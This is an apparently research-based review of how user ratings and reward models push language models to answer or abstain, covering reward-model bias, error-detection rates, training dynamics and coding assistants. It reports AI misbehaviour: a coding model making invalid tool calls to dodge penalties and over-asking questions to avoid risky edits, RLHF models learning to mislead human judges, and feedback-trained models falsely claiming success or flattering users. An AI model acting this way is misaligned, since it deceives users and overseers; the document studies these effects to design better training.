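In RLHF, a model usually learns from ratings through a reward model, which may exaggerate people's preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-reply pairs about capital cities. Plain replies ("It's…") scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's…") 0.82 and hedged ones ("I think it's…") −1.86.

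The training data for this reward model showed much milder preferences. Zhou and colleagues searched four of its training datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters disliked hedging but did not favor emphasis. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so this is imperfect evidence about people.

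Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that led a standard ranking at the time. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others plain. A good reward model would prefer the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five preferred the plain version of a wrong answer. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

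Fein and colleagues largely corrected this without collecting new ratings. They compared each model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component from the activity before the model computed its score. The corrected models preferred plain answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where they had not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

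Developers also use language models to grade replies, and these models can penalize hedging even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave each model a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct replies when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while for GPT-4 Turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Hedging hardly affected the nine people who did the same task on a sample of 100 replies. They were 87.3% accurate on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones.

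All three studies used hedged answers, which still give the user something to act on. Their results suggest that a reward model would also score a bare "I don't know" poorly, but a developer should test this directly by scoring a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention for each of a few hundred questions.

### When people accept uncertainty

Users may dislike "I don't know" partly because the reply doesn't help them. The best evidence on wording concerns safety refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of a request and a response. Responses that gave general information but left out the risky details reduced negative perceptions by over 50% compared with flat refusals. The six reward models they tested undervalued this partial help, so training on such scores might not teach a model to refuse in the way people mind least.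 A system that abstains could offer similar help by telling the patient that some antibiotics interact with blood thinners, that it isn't sure about hers, and that a pharmacist can check.

People may also accept uncertain advice more readily than uncertain advisers. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Gaertig and Simmons, "Do people inherently dislike uncertain advice?", as evidence that people did not necessarily react badly when advisers expressed uncertainty. But Wen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's confidence in an AI system and their acceptance of its answers. Accepting fewer answers is the right reaction, though, if the hedged answers are less reliable.

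People reacted this way in a trivia game in Zhou and colleagues' study. An imaginary AI agent named the capitals of little-known countries, and 25 players decided whether to accept each answer or look it up later. They gained a point for accepting a right answer and lost one for accepting a wrong answer. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, the players learned within about 20 rounds to accept 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. They could use the agent's uncertainty well when it was reliable and mistakes lost them points.

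The stakes also mattered to users of AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that they generally welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work such as drafting policy, and preferred it to speculation. Others found it a waste of time, and one said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Some wanted the assistant to suggest where else to look.

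An abstention can also change how people treat the system's later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either advised every time or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random and the advice was equally good in both groups, so any difference came from how people reacted to the abstentions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the adviser sometimes abstained, while people less confident in their expertise tended to accept less. These self-described experts seem to have found it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own judgment.

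Nahar and colleagues found no comparable benefit, as their participants did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it had declined other questions. One difference is that Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that their adviser would give advice selectively. Without that explanation, people may just see a system that sometimes fails. A developer who wants users to value a system's caution may have to explain to them why it declines some questions. The developer should also measure experts' and novices' reactions separately, because an average could hide opposite reactions.

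### How often users miss a wrong answer

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the person giving feedback recognizes as wrong. Users can penalize only the errors they notice, so a low detection rate makes feedback favor answering over saying "I don't know."

Zhou and colleagues ran another version of their trivia game in which the agent was sometimes confidently wrong. Players accepted 73% of those wrong answers, so they detected at most 27%. The researchers had chosen capitals that players were unlikely to know, but people also tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know.

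Nahar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaate and others (2025) with AI-generated personas, simulated people that users can question. When asked about something they had no information on, the personas made up an answer 52% of the time, and users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases. In Nahar and colleagues' own study, participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 out of 5 and right answers at about 3.9, so the typical participant only mildly suspected the wrong ones.

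A reasonable starting guess, then, is that users notice between a quarter and a half of plausible factual errors, though the rate probably varies a lot by task. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run, but the patient might never learn that her antibiotic caused a bleed, or might learn it long after she rated the answer. An AI answer can also make people less doubtful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that people with access to AI advice became less willing to decline a question themselves, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

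The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that users think are wrong. A developer can measure it for a product by asking a random sample of users whether they think the answer they just received is right, and having experts grade the same answers. The thumbs-down rate on wrong answers is not a substitute, because it also depends on how many users click. The developer needs to repeat the measurement after retraining, since training on feedback can make errors harder to notice.

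### Who leaves a rating

Most people never rate a response. Hearts on Meta's chatbot, for example, are so rare that a small, unusual group of users can determine what a reward model learns.

Little is known about who belongs to this group, but it clearly isn't a random sample. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined praise and complaints in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS, the requests that attracted feedback were slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. Some of the praise came from people who were trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. Chatbot Arena's voters are also self-selected, as Pasch notes, and many people who ask medical questions would never visit a site for comparing models.

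The same study of conversations is evidence that users don't strongly dislike refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among the rest. Users mostly complained about poor answers. But a lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because the AVA user who gives up and goes to Google doesn't leave one. If the people who most dislike abstention leave, ratings from those who stay will make it look more acceptable than it is.

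Missed errors bias the ratings in the other direction, because users notice every "I don't know" but only some wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 wrong answers and abstains 1,000 times, users notice 30% of the errors, and one in twenty annoyed users clicks thumbs-down. Even if noticed errors and abstentions annoy users equally, the developer sees 15 complaints about wrong answers and 50 about abstentions.

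To reduce these biases, a developer can ask a random sample of users for ratings and compare them with the ratings that volunteers give. The developer can also record what users do when they don't leave a rating, such as rephrasing the question or ending the conversation. Neither method reaches people who have stopped using the system, so the developer should follow up with former users too.

### Logging abstentions and reactions to them

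A thumbs-down on "I don't know" may mean that the system should have answered, or that the user disliked a justified abstention. To tell which, the developer needs to know what the system would have answered and how likely that answer was to be right.

An abstention is needless if the system's answers to similar questions are right more often than the threshold requires, so a developer can judge this only from a group of such questions. A single withheld answer that turns out to be right is not enough evidence. With a threshold of 75%, the system should withhold answers that have a 60% chance of being right, and about six in ten of those will be right. Building a log that supports this judgment takes five steps.

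1. **Record the abstention.** Save the question, the wording of the reply, the threshold, and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. **Sort it by reason.** Separate uncertainty from missing tools or data and from safety refusals. *WildReward* (2026) includes a prompt with which a language model identifies refusals in user logs and sorts them by whether the request was harmful. It can pick out safety refusals, but it would class an honest "I don't know" to a harmless question as unjustified, so abstentions need a category of their own.
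3. **Recover the withheld answer.** If the system didn't produce one, run the question again in the background without the option to abstain, and save the answer and its confidence.
4. **Grade a random sample.** Have experts check withheld answers, including ones that nobody rated, and group them by topic and confidence. If the share of right answers in a group is above the threshold, abstentions in that group are needless. If it is below, they are justified.
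5. **Add the reactions.** Compare the thumbs-down rate in the two groups, keeping volunteered ratings apart from requested ones.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) used the third step on questions with two possible answers. When models had to answer questions they had abstained on, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper treats this as a bias towards abstaining. As a group, these abstentions were needless if the threshold for answering is 50%, but justified if it is 75%. The models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the questions being unanswerable, which shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a model's own explanation.

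Once the log separates the cases, a thumbs-down can lead to different responses.

| Case | Likely complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Needless abstention | The system could have answered | Improve the confidence estimate, and reward answering such questions |
| Justified abstention | The reply gave too little help | Compare different wordings of the abstention, but don't reward guessing |
| Missing tool or data | The product lacks a feature | Consider adding it |
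| Safety refusal | The user disagrees with a rule | Review the rule separately |

Suppose the patient gives a thumbs-down when the assistant withholds an answer about her antibiotic that it is 60% confident in. Experts grade 200 withheld answers about drug interactions that had similar confidence estimates and find that 116 (58%) are right. This is well below the 75% threshold, so the abstention was justified and the developer should look for a more helpful reply. If 170 (85%) had been right, the confidence estimate would be too low and the assistant should have answered. The thumbs-down alone is not a reason to lower the threshold in either case. It would be a reason if follow-up questions showed that abstaining does more harm than the developer had assumed, for example because patients were skipping their medicine when they couldn't reach a pharmacist.

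## Working out which way feedback will push

User ratings and the detection rate together determine the implied threshold, which is the abstention threshold that would earn the most reward under a given feedback signal. Training on the feedback pushes the system to answer more if the implied threshold is below its current one, and to abstain more if it is above. A developer can therefore estimate the direction before training.

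### The implied threshold

The following model is original and untested, not a published result. It adds a detection rate to Chow's rule.

A right answer earns *c*. A wrong answer earns *w* if the user notices the error, but it also earns *c* if the user doesn't, because to that user it looks right. An abstention earns *a*, and *d* is the detection rate. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the chance that it is wrong and the user notices is (1 − *p*)*d*. Only then does the reward drop from *c* to *w*, so answering earns on average

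*c* − (1 − *p*)*d*(*c* − *w*).

This is more than *a* when

*p* > 1 − (*c* − *a*) / (*d*(*c* − *w*)).

The right-hand side is the implied threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a noticed error −1 and an abstention 0. If users notice every error, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 50%, as in Chow's rule. If they notice 80% of errors, it is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. If they notice only half, it is zero, and the system scores highest by never abstaining. If users also dislike "I don't know" enough to give it −0.5, the threshold when they notice 80% of errors is only about 6%.

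| Detection rate | Abstaining earns 0.5 | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstaining earns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 69% | 37.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

User feedback can discourage abstention even when users don't dislike it. In the middle column, users are neutral about "I don't know" and punish a noticed error as strongly as they reward a right answer. If they notice between a quarter and a half of errors, which is a reasonable guess from the few measurements available, the system still does best by always guessing.

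The detection rate also varies by topic, so one product has many implied thresholds. If abstaining scores 0, the implied threshold is 47% for coding questions, where users notice 95% of errors, and zero for drug questions, where they notice 30%. Feedback therefore encourages guessing most where users are least likely to notice errors, as with the patient who asks about her antibiotic.

A developer who wants to keep a threshold of 75% can reward abstention, with a reward of 0.6 if users detect 80% of errors and 0.85 if they detect 30%. The developer can also leave the reward for abstention at 0 and increase the penalty for noticed errors. That penalty has to be 3 points if users detect every error, 4 if they detect 80%, and about 12 if they detect 30%. Both corrections require measuring the detection rate.

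The formula assumes that the system's estimate of its chances of being right is accurate, that training finds the behavior with the highest reward, that every reply gets a rating, and that users never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. In practice, none of these assumptions holds exactly, and the last two are easy to relax.

If users wrongly reject a share *f* of right answers, the implied threshold becomes (*d* − *k*)/(*d* − *f*), where *k* is (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *w*) and *f* is smaller than *d*. In the example with 80% detection and neutral abstention, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the implied threshold from 37.5% to 43%, which pushes the system towards abstaining more often.

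Missing ratings matter more. If a developer counts a missing rating as zero, each value in the formula has to be multiplied by the chance that a user leaves a rating. Some signals, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, are only positive, so an error that a user notices earns 0. "I don't know" also earns 0 if nobody gives it a heart. This makes *a* and *w* equal, so the implied threshold is zero at every detection rate, even if users notice every error. Meta combined hearts with other rewards, which could offset this.

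Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a reward with the same flaw in an early phase of their work for *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions. They trained other versions with a reward based on a stated threshold *t*, which gave 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for an abstention. They scored both groups with the threshold-based reward at thresholds of 60% and 80%. On trivia questions, the versions trained with that reward averaged 0.03 points and the others averaged −0.13, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by never answering.

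### Why abstention can fall gradually

The implied threshold is where training would lead if it ran long enough. How fast it would get there depends on how the training program adjusts the model. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which make each sampled reply more or less likely according to its reward.

Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives the update for a simple case in which each action has a weight and a larger weight means a higher probability. Suppose there are just two actions, answering and abstaining. Let *q* be the abstention rate on one type of question, and let *G* be the reward gap, the average reward for answering minus the reward for abstaining. Averaging Walton's update over the two actions shows that the log-odds of abstaining, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), fall at each update by

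*s* × *G* × *q*(1 − *q*),

where the step size *s* is twice the learning rate in Walton's formula, because each update lowers the weight for abstaining and raises the weight for answering by the same amount. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is there because training needs examples of both actions to compare them. It is largest at an abstention rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as either action becomes rare.

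Suppose the answer to the patient's question is 60% likely to be right and users notice half of the errors. With the same values as before, answering earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6 and abstaining earns 0, so the gap is 0.6. Suppose also that the system abstains on 30% of such questions and the step size is 1. The log-odds of abstaining start at −0.847 and fall by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 to −0.973, an abstention rate of 27.4%. Repeating the calculation gives the following path.

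| Update | Abstention rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | |
| 1 | 27.4% | −2.6 |
| 2 | 25.1% | −2.3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| 4 | 21.2% | −1.8 |
| 5 | 19.6% | −1.6 |

The system now abstains a third less often, though no single drop reached three points. But the step size is arbitrary, and a much larger one would produce an obvious drop. So the model shows only that abstention can decline gradually under a constant reward.

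The decline also slows down. The abstention rate takes 16 updates to fall to 10%, about 35 to reach 5%, and more than 170 to reach 1%. If the developer corrects the reward at 1%, so that abstaining earns 0.6 more than answering, the rate takes another 170 updates or more to return to 30%. Starting from 20%, it would take five or six. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes this problem more generally. When an inferior action dominates, standard policy gradients can be exponentially slow to leave it, and can even make the best action less likely at first. The paper proposes a modified update that gives more weight to actions that are both rare and successful.

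Sampling makes recovery harder still. Terven and colleagues had their model write eight replies to each question and compared each reply's reward with the average of the others in its group. If all eight replies are answers, raising the stated threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The comparison cancels this out, so the larger penalty for errors has no direct effect on training. If replies are independent, a group of eight contains no abstentions 6% of the time when the abstention rate is 30%, but 66% of the time when it is 5% and 92% of the time when it is 1%. A developer may therefore have to restore some abstentions by training on written examples before a better reward can have any effect.

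The factor *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on Walton's particular update. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that the change in how often a model displays a behavior equals the covariance between whether a reply displays it and the factor by which the update multiplies that reply's probability. Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation. For abstention, the covariance is *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference between the average multiplier for abstentions and the average for answers. In the first update above, those averages are 0.914 and 1.037, and *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.21. Multiplying 0.21 by the difference of −0.123 gives the fall of 2.6 points.

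Feedback can therefore change how often a model abstains even when the reward doesn't depend on abstention. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", which was right in a fixed share of cases. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions was never rewarded directly, but it had often coincided with giving the correct answer. In the same way, a reward for detailed replies could make a model abstain less, because "I don't know" is short.

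A developer might be able to predict before training how feedback will change a model's rate of abstention. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, and the advantage the reward gave it, to predict how it would evolve. A related equation predicted gains in reward across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. That result concerns reward scores, not abstention, but the inputs for abstention are easy to collect. The developer would need the current abstention rate and the difference in reward between abstaining and answering for each type of question.

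Real systems also have more than two options. They can give partial help, such as telling the patient general information and sending her to a pharmacist for the rest. Suppose users like partial help exactly as much as a confident guess, but the model starts out guessing ten times as often. The guess then gets more reinforcement because it comes up more often. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, when two actions are equally rewarded, the one that is more likely at the start keeps increasing its lead. A developer who wants partial help to replace bare abstentions should therefore make it common before training on feedback begins.

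### Coding assistants that learned to hold back

User feedback led Cursor's Tab feature to make fewer suggestions. The simplified version of its reward favors showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model, which Cursor announced in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so on balance the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected.

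Unlike a typical chatbot, Tab gets no penalty for making no suggestion, and programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds, since ignoring one and continuing to type counts as rejecting it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and at the time of the announcement, Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. They release so often because the policy gradient is only valid for data from the version being trained.

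The 25% is still the chance of acceptance, not correctness. If programmers accept every correct suggestion and a fifth of the wrong ones, a suggestion with about a 6% chance of being right has a 25% chance of being accepted. The same reward can therefore produce a system that users find suitably quiet but that still suggests a lot of bad code.

Composer, Cursor's coding model, asked too many clarifying questions to avoid risky edits until the team changed its reward. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under the original reward, asking another one never became a disadvantage. If a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one −3 and a question 0, and users notice every bad edit, the formula gives a threshold of 75% for making an edit. Deducting half a point for each question would lower it to 62.5%.

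Jackson and colleagues found that Composer also learned to avoid penalties in a less obvious way, by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had been discarding examples with invalid calls, such as a terminal command in the wrong format, so these attempts never counted against the model. Counting invalid calls as failures solved the problem.

The same could happen with abstention if a developer drops every "I don't know" from the training data because it contains no answer to rate. If training compares each reply with the average reward over many tasks, leaving a reply out has the same direct effect as giving it an average score. An attempt at a hard question would probably score below average, so dropping abstentions from the data could make the system abstain more often.

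### Acceptance as a measure of value

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold for coding assistants from the programmer's time. Without a suggestion, the programmer spends time *W* writing the code. With one, the programmer first spends time *V* checking it. If the programmer accepts it, which happens with probability *P*, editing takes a further time *E*, and otherwise the programmer writes the code anyway. The suggestion therefore saves time on average when *P*(*W* − *E*) > *V*, or

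*P* > *V* / (*W* − *E*).

Any delay while the programmer waits for the suggestion adds to *V*. The right threshold changes from one suggestion to the next. If checking takes 4 seconds, editing 10 and writing 30, the threshold is 4/(30 − 10), or 20%. If the code is harder to read and checking takes 8 seconds, it is 40%.

In practice, the times were too hard to predict. The best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. So Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and hid the suggestions that programmers were most likely to reject. They tested it on past data from 535 programmers who had used GitHub's Copilot. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two and an original acceptance rate of 22.5%.

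| Suggestions hidden | Hidden suggestions that would have been rejected | Accepted suggestions lost | Acceptance rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 28% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues give a rate of 45.6% for the last row but expected that figure to be an overestimate. Either way, the acceptance rate improves while programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have used. A developer who rewards the acceptance *rate* encourages silence, because the surest way to raise it is to show only the suggestions most likely to be accepted. Rewarding the *number* of accepted suggestions uses the same clicks but has the opposite effect, because hiding a suggestion can never increase the total.

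A rejection is also weaker evidence against a suggestion than it seems. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers watched recordings of their work and labeled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%. Some rejections must therefore have come from programmers who were busy with something else. In the implied-threshold model, these rejections count as false alarms and push the system towards silence.

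Acceptance can also favor fragments. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the acceptance model to predict which piece a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already included the first line or more of code, that piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. They attribute this to one line being more likely to be right than a whole function. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, so it may have picked up a bias towards short ones from those.

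GitHub encountered this problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but the team realized this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It began to also count the accepted characters that stay in the programmer's code, so a suggestion that is accepted and later deleted no longer counts as a success. This delay gives programmers time to find errors, which raises the detection rate in the formula. A medical assistant could similarly ask the patient a week later how the advice turned out.

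The change did not solve the problem, because an early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overly long completions padded with comments. GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments. Counting abstentions would miss both short and padded suggestions, because the model still gives an answer, even if it is less useful.

### Learning when only some outcomes are visible

The calculations so far assume that the system knows how likely it is to be right. A system that has to learn this from feedback has another problem, because users can rate only the answers they see. When the assistant tells the patient that it doesn't know, nobody finds out whether the answer it withheld was right.

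Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, because someone sorting apples has to bite into one to find out whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) sets out the formal version, in which a learner labels a series of items 0 or 1 and sees the true label only when it chooses 1, which for an assistant means answering.

This one-sided feedback leads to too much abstention. Suppose users notice every error, and an assistant with an accuracy threshold of 75% tries ten questions on each new topic and continues only if it gets at least eight right. On a topic where its true accuracy is 80%, it will fail this trial 32% of the time. It will then abstain on that topic permanently, even though it is accurate enough to answer, because it gets no more evidence. On a topic where its true accuracy is 60%, it will pass 17% of the time, but it will then keep answering, and its errors will soon correct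 the overestimate.

Unnoticed errors push the other way, toward answering. If users see only half of the errors, an accuracy of 60% looks like 80%, and the assistant will usually pass its trial on a topic it should avoid. The overall direction therefore depends on whether withheld answers or unnoticed errors distort the record more, which can differ between topics in the same product.

The usual remedy for one-sided feedback is to have the system answer some randomly chosen questions on which it would otherwise abstain. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that this randomness is not always necessary. If a system can learn a task in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every label, it can also learn that task from one-sided feedback without randomness. User questions are much messier than that setting. Random tests would be unacceptable for drug questions anyway, but experts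 can grade a sample of the withheld answers without showing them to patients.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) suggests a way to learn more from each rating. When the system answers and learns the true label, it can work out how every other rule it was considering would have done on that question. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply a similar idea to a language model that receives only a thumbs up or down. For each question, their algorithm draws a threshold at random from a fixed grid and uses it to decide whether to answer or abstain. It then gives less weight to thresholds that do badly.

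If the model answers with a confidence score of 60%, every threshold up to 60% would have allowed that answer, so a single thumbs-down counts against all of them. If it abstains at that score, every threshold above 60% would also have made it abstain, and the penalty for abstaining is already known. The algorithm therefore needs far fewer ratings than a method that learns about one threshold at a time.

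Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far selective risk can exceed a chosen target, even when the questions change unpredictably. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions make it ten times tighter. In their tests on trivia and dialogue with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, the risk stayed under control.

However, the guarantee covers only the errors that users report. If users notice half of the wrong answers and give a thumbs-up to the rest, a system that exactly meets a 10% target is actually wrong 20% of the time. If they notice only 30%, it is wrong a third of the time. To use this method safely, a developer would have to divide the measured error rate by the share of wrong answers that users notice.

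Some systems get the opposite kind of feedback and learn the correct answer only when they abstain. If the assistant refers the patient to a pharmacist who records the correct answer, it learns from every referral, but its own answers go unchecked. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Its example is a small device, such as a smart speaker, that can classify a request itself or send it to a more accurate model on a server.

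The benchmark is the rule in a given collection that abstains least among those that never make a mistake. The learner should make few mistakes and should not abstain much more often than this rule. The basic algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules and removes any rule it finds to be wrong. When the remaining rules disagree about a question, it abstains with a small fixed probability to check the correct answer, and otherwise gives one of their answers. More frequent checks remove bad rules sooner but add needless abstentions.

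Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Over *T* questions, the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of excess abstentions must grow at least in proportion to *T*. For example, it takes roughly a thousand checks to tell an answer that is always right from one that is wrong once in a thousand times. If the answer is always right, every check is an excess abstention. A learner that makes far fewer checks risks about a thousand mistakes over a million questions.

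Ignoring constant factors, a learner facing a million questions could limit mistakes and excess abstentions to about 1,000 each. To reduce mistakes to 100, it would need about 10,000 excess abstentions. The proof covers worst cases, and the learner did better in practice. On small photographs and gas-sensor readings, with 600 candidate rules, it came close to the best combinations of mistakes and abstentions that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, knowing every label.

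For the medical assistant, this suggests sending a small random share of questions to a pharmacist even when the system is confident. These referrals slightly lower coverage, but they reveal errors that patients would miss, so the developer can estimate the system's accuracy without relying on ratings alone.

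## What training experiments show about abstention

The implied threshold predicts which way a reward should push a model. Experiments can test whether models move that way, but few have used ratings from real users. Some researchers trained models on human preferences, some on the ratings of simulated users, and some on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Only the first two resemble user feedback, but the experiments with automatic checks are still useful because they usually measure abstention directly, which the others rarely do.

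### Human preferences

Reward models tend to favor replies that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same reply and added a confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the reply was good or bad.

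Preference training also made models state higher confidence. Leng and colleagues tested two open models on commonsense questions, each before and after preference training. The earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. When the researchers ran standard RLHF themselves, accuracy generally rose, but calibration got worse and stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores can't have been the direct cause. Perhaps the model learned to sound more confident in general.

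Their main remedy adds invented confidence scores to existing comparisons and retrains the reward model on them, so that it learns to reward high confidence in the replies people chose and low confidence in those they rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard RLHF, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The method doesn't require correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them, but it relies on people having chosen the better reply. If they chose a wrong answer because they missed the error, the reward model learns to reward high confidence in that error.

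Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence, not abstention. Higher stated confidence can lower the effective threshold of an external rule that uses confidence to decide when to abstain, as can the overconfidence that Moon found after preference training. Neither finding shows that a model that decides for itself will say "I don't know" less often.

Preference training can also change how many errors people notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with a bonus for judging correctly. The judges had the passage and three minutes for each answer.

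RLHF barely improved the answers, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column uses the implied-threshold formula from the previous section, with 1 point for an answer that seems right, −1 for a noticed error and 0.5 for abstaining.

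| Source of the reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Detection rate | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 58% → 28% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 53% → 16% |

In this example, the implied threshold falls by more than half even though people value abstention exactly as much as before. The fall would affect the next round of training, when the developer collects new ratings from people who see the more persuasive answers, so feedback could lower the threshold further with each round.

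The trained models learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. In a parallel experiment on programming, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. That experiment replaced human judgment with an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests. None of these models could abstain, since the question-answering model had to choose one of two options. The experiments therefore show that training can lower how often people detect errors, but the effect on abstention is inferred.

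The most direct evidence on preference training and abstention goes against the hypothesis. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have false premises, some can't be answered by anyone, and some omit essential information, such as a question about a dog's medicine dose that doesn't give the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, also counting replies that expressed uncertainty or answered only part of the question. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

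The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version for each stage of training. The first stage teaches the model to imitate good replies, the second trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the third rewards answers that a program can verify. Abstention on these questions mostly rose through the first two stages, but it fell sharply in the first stage on questions whose context left out a necessary detail, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. Abstention then fell in the third stage. The pattern was similar in a larger model.

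So training on preferences doesn't always reduce abstention. But Tülu's preference data are a curated research collection, and ratings from people who want an answer could have a different effect. The benchmark tests whether a model recognizes questions without a good answer, and a model could improve at that while becoming more willing to answer the patient's question about her antibiotic when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

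### Simulated and real users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with these users, and another language model estimated how each would rate the conversation. Training then made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers built four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating, but they did not measure abstention.

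| Situation | What users rated well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot as a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
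| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

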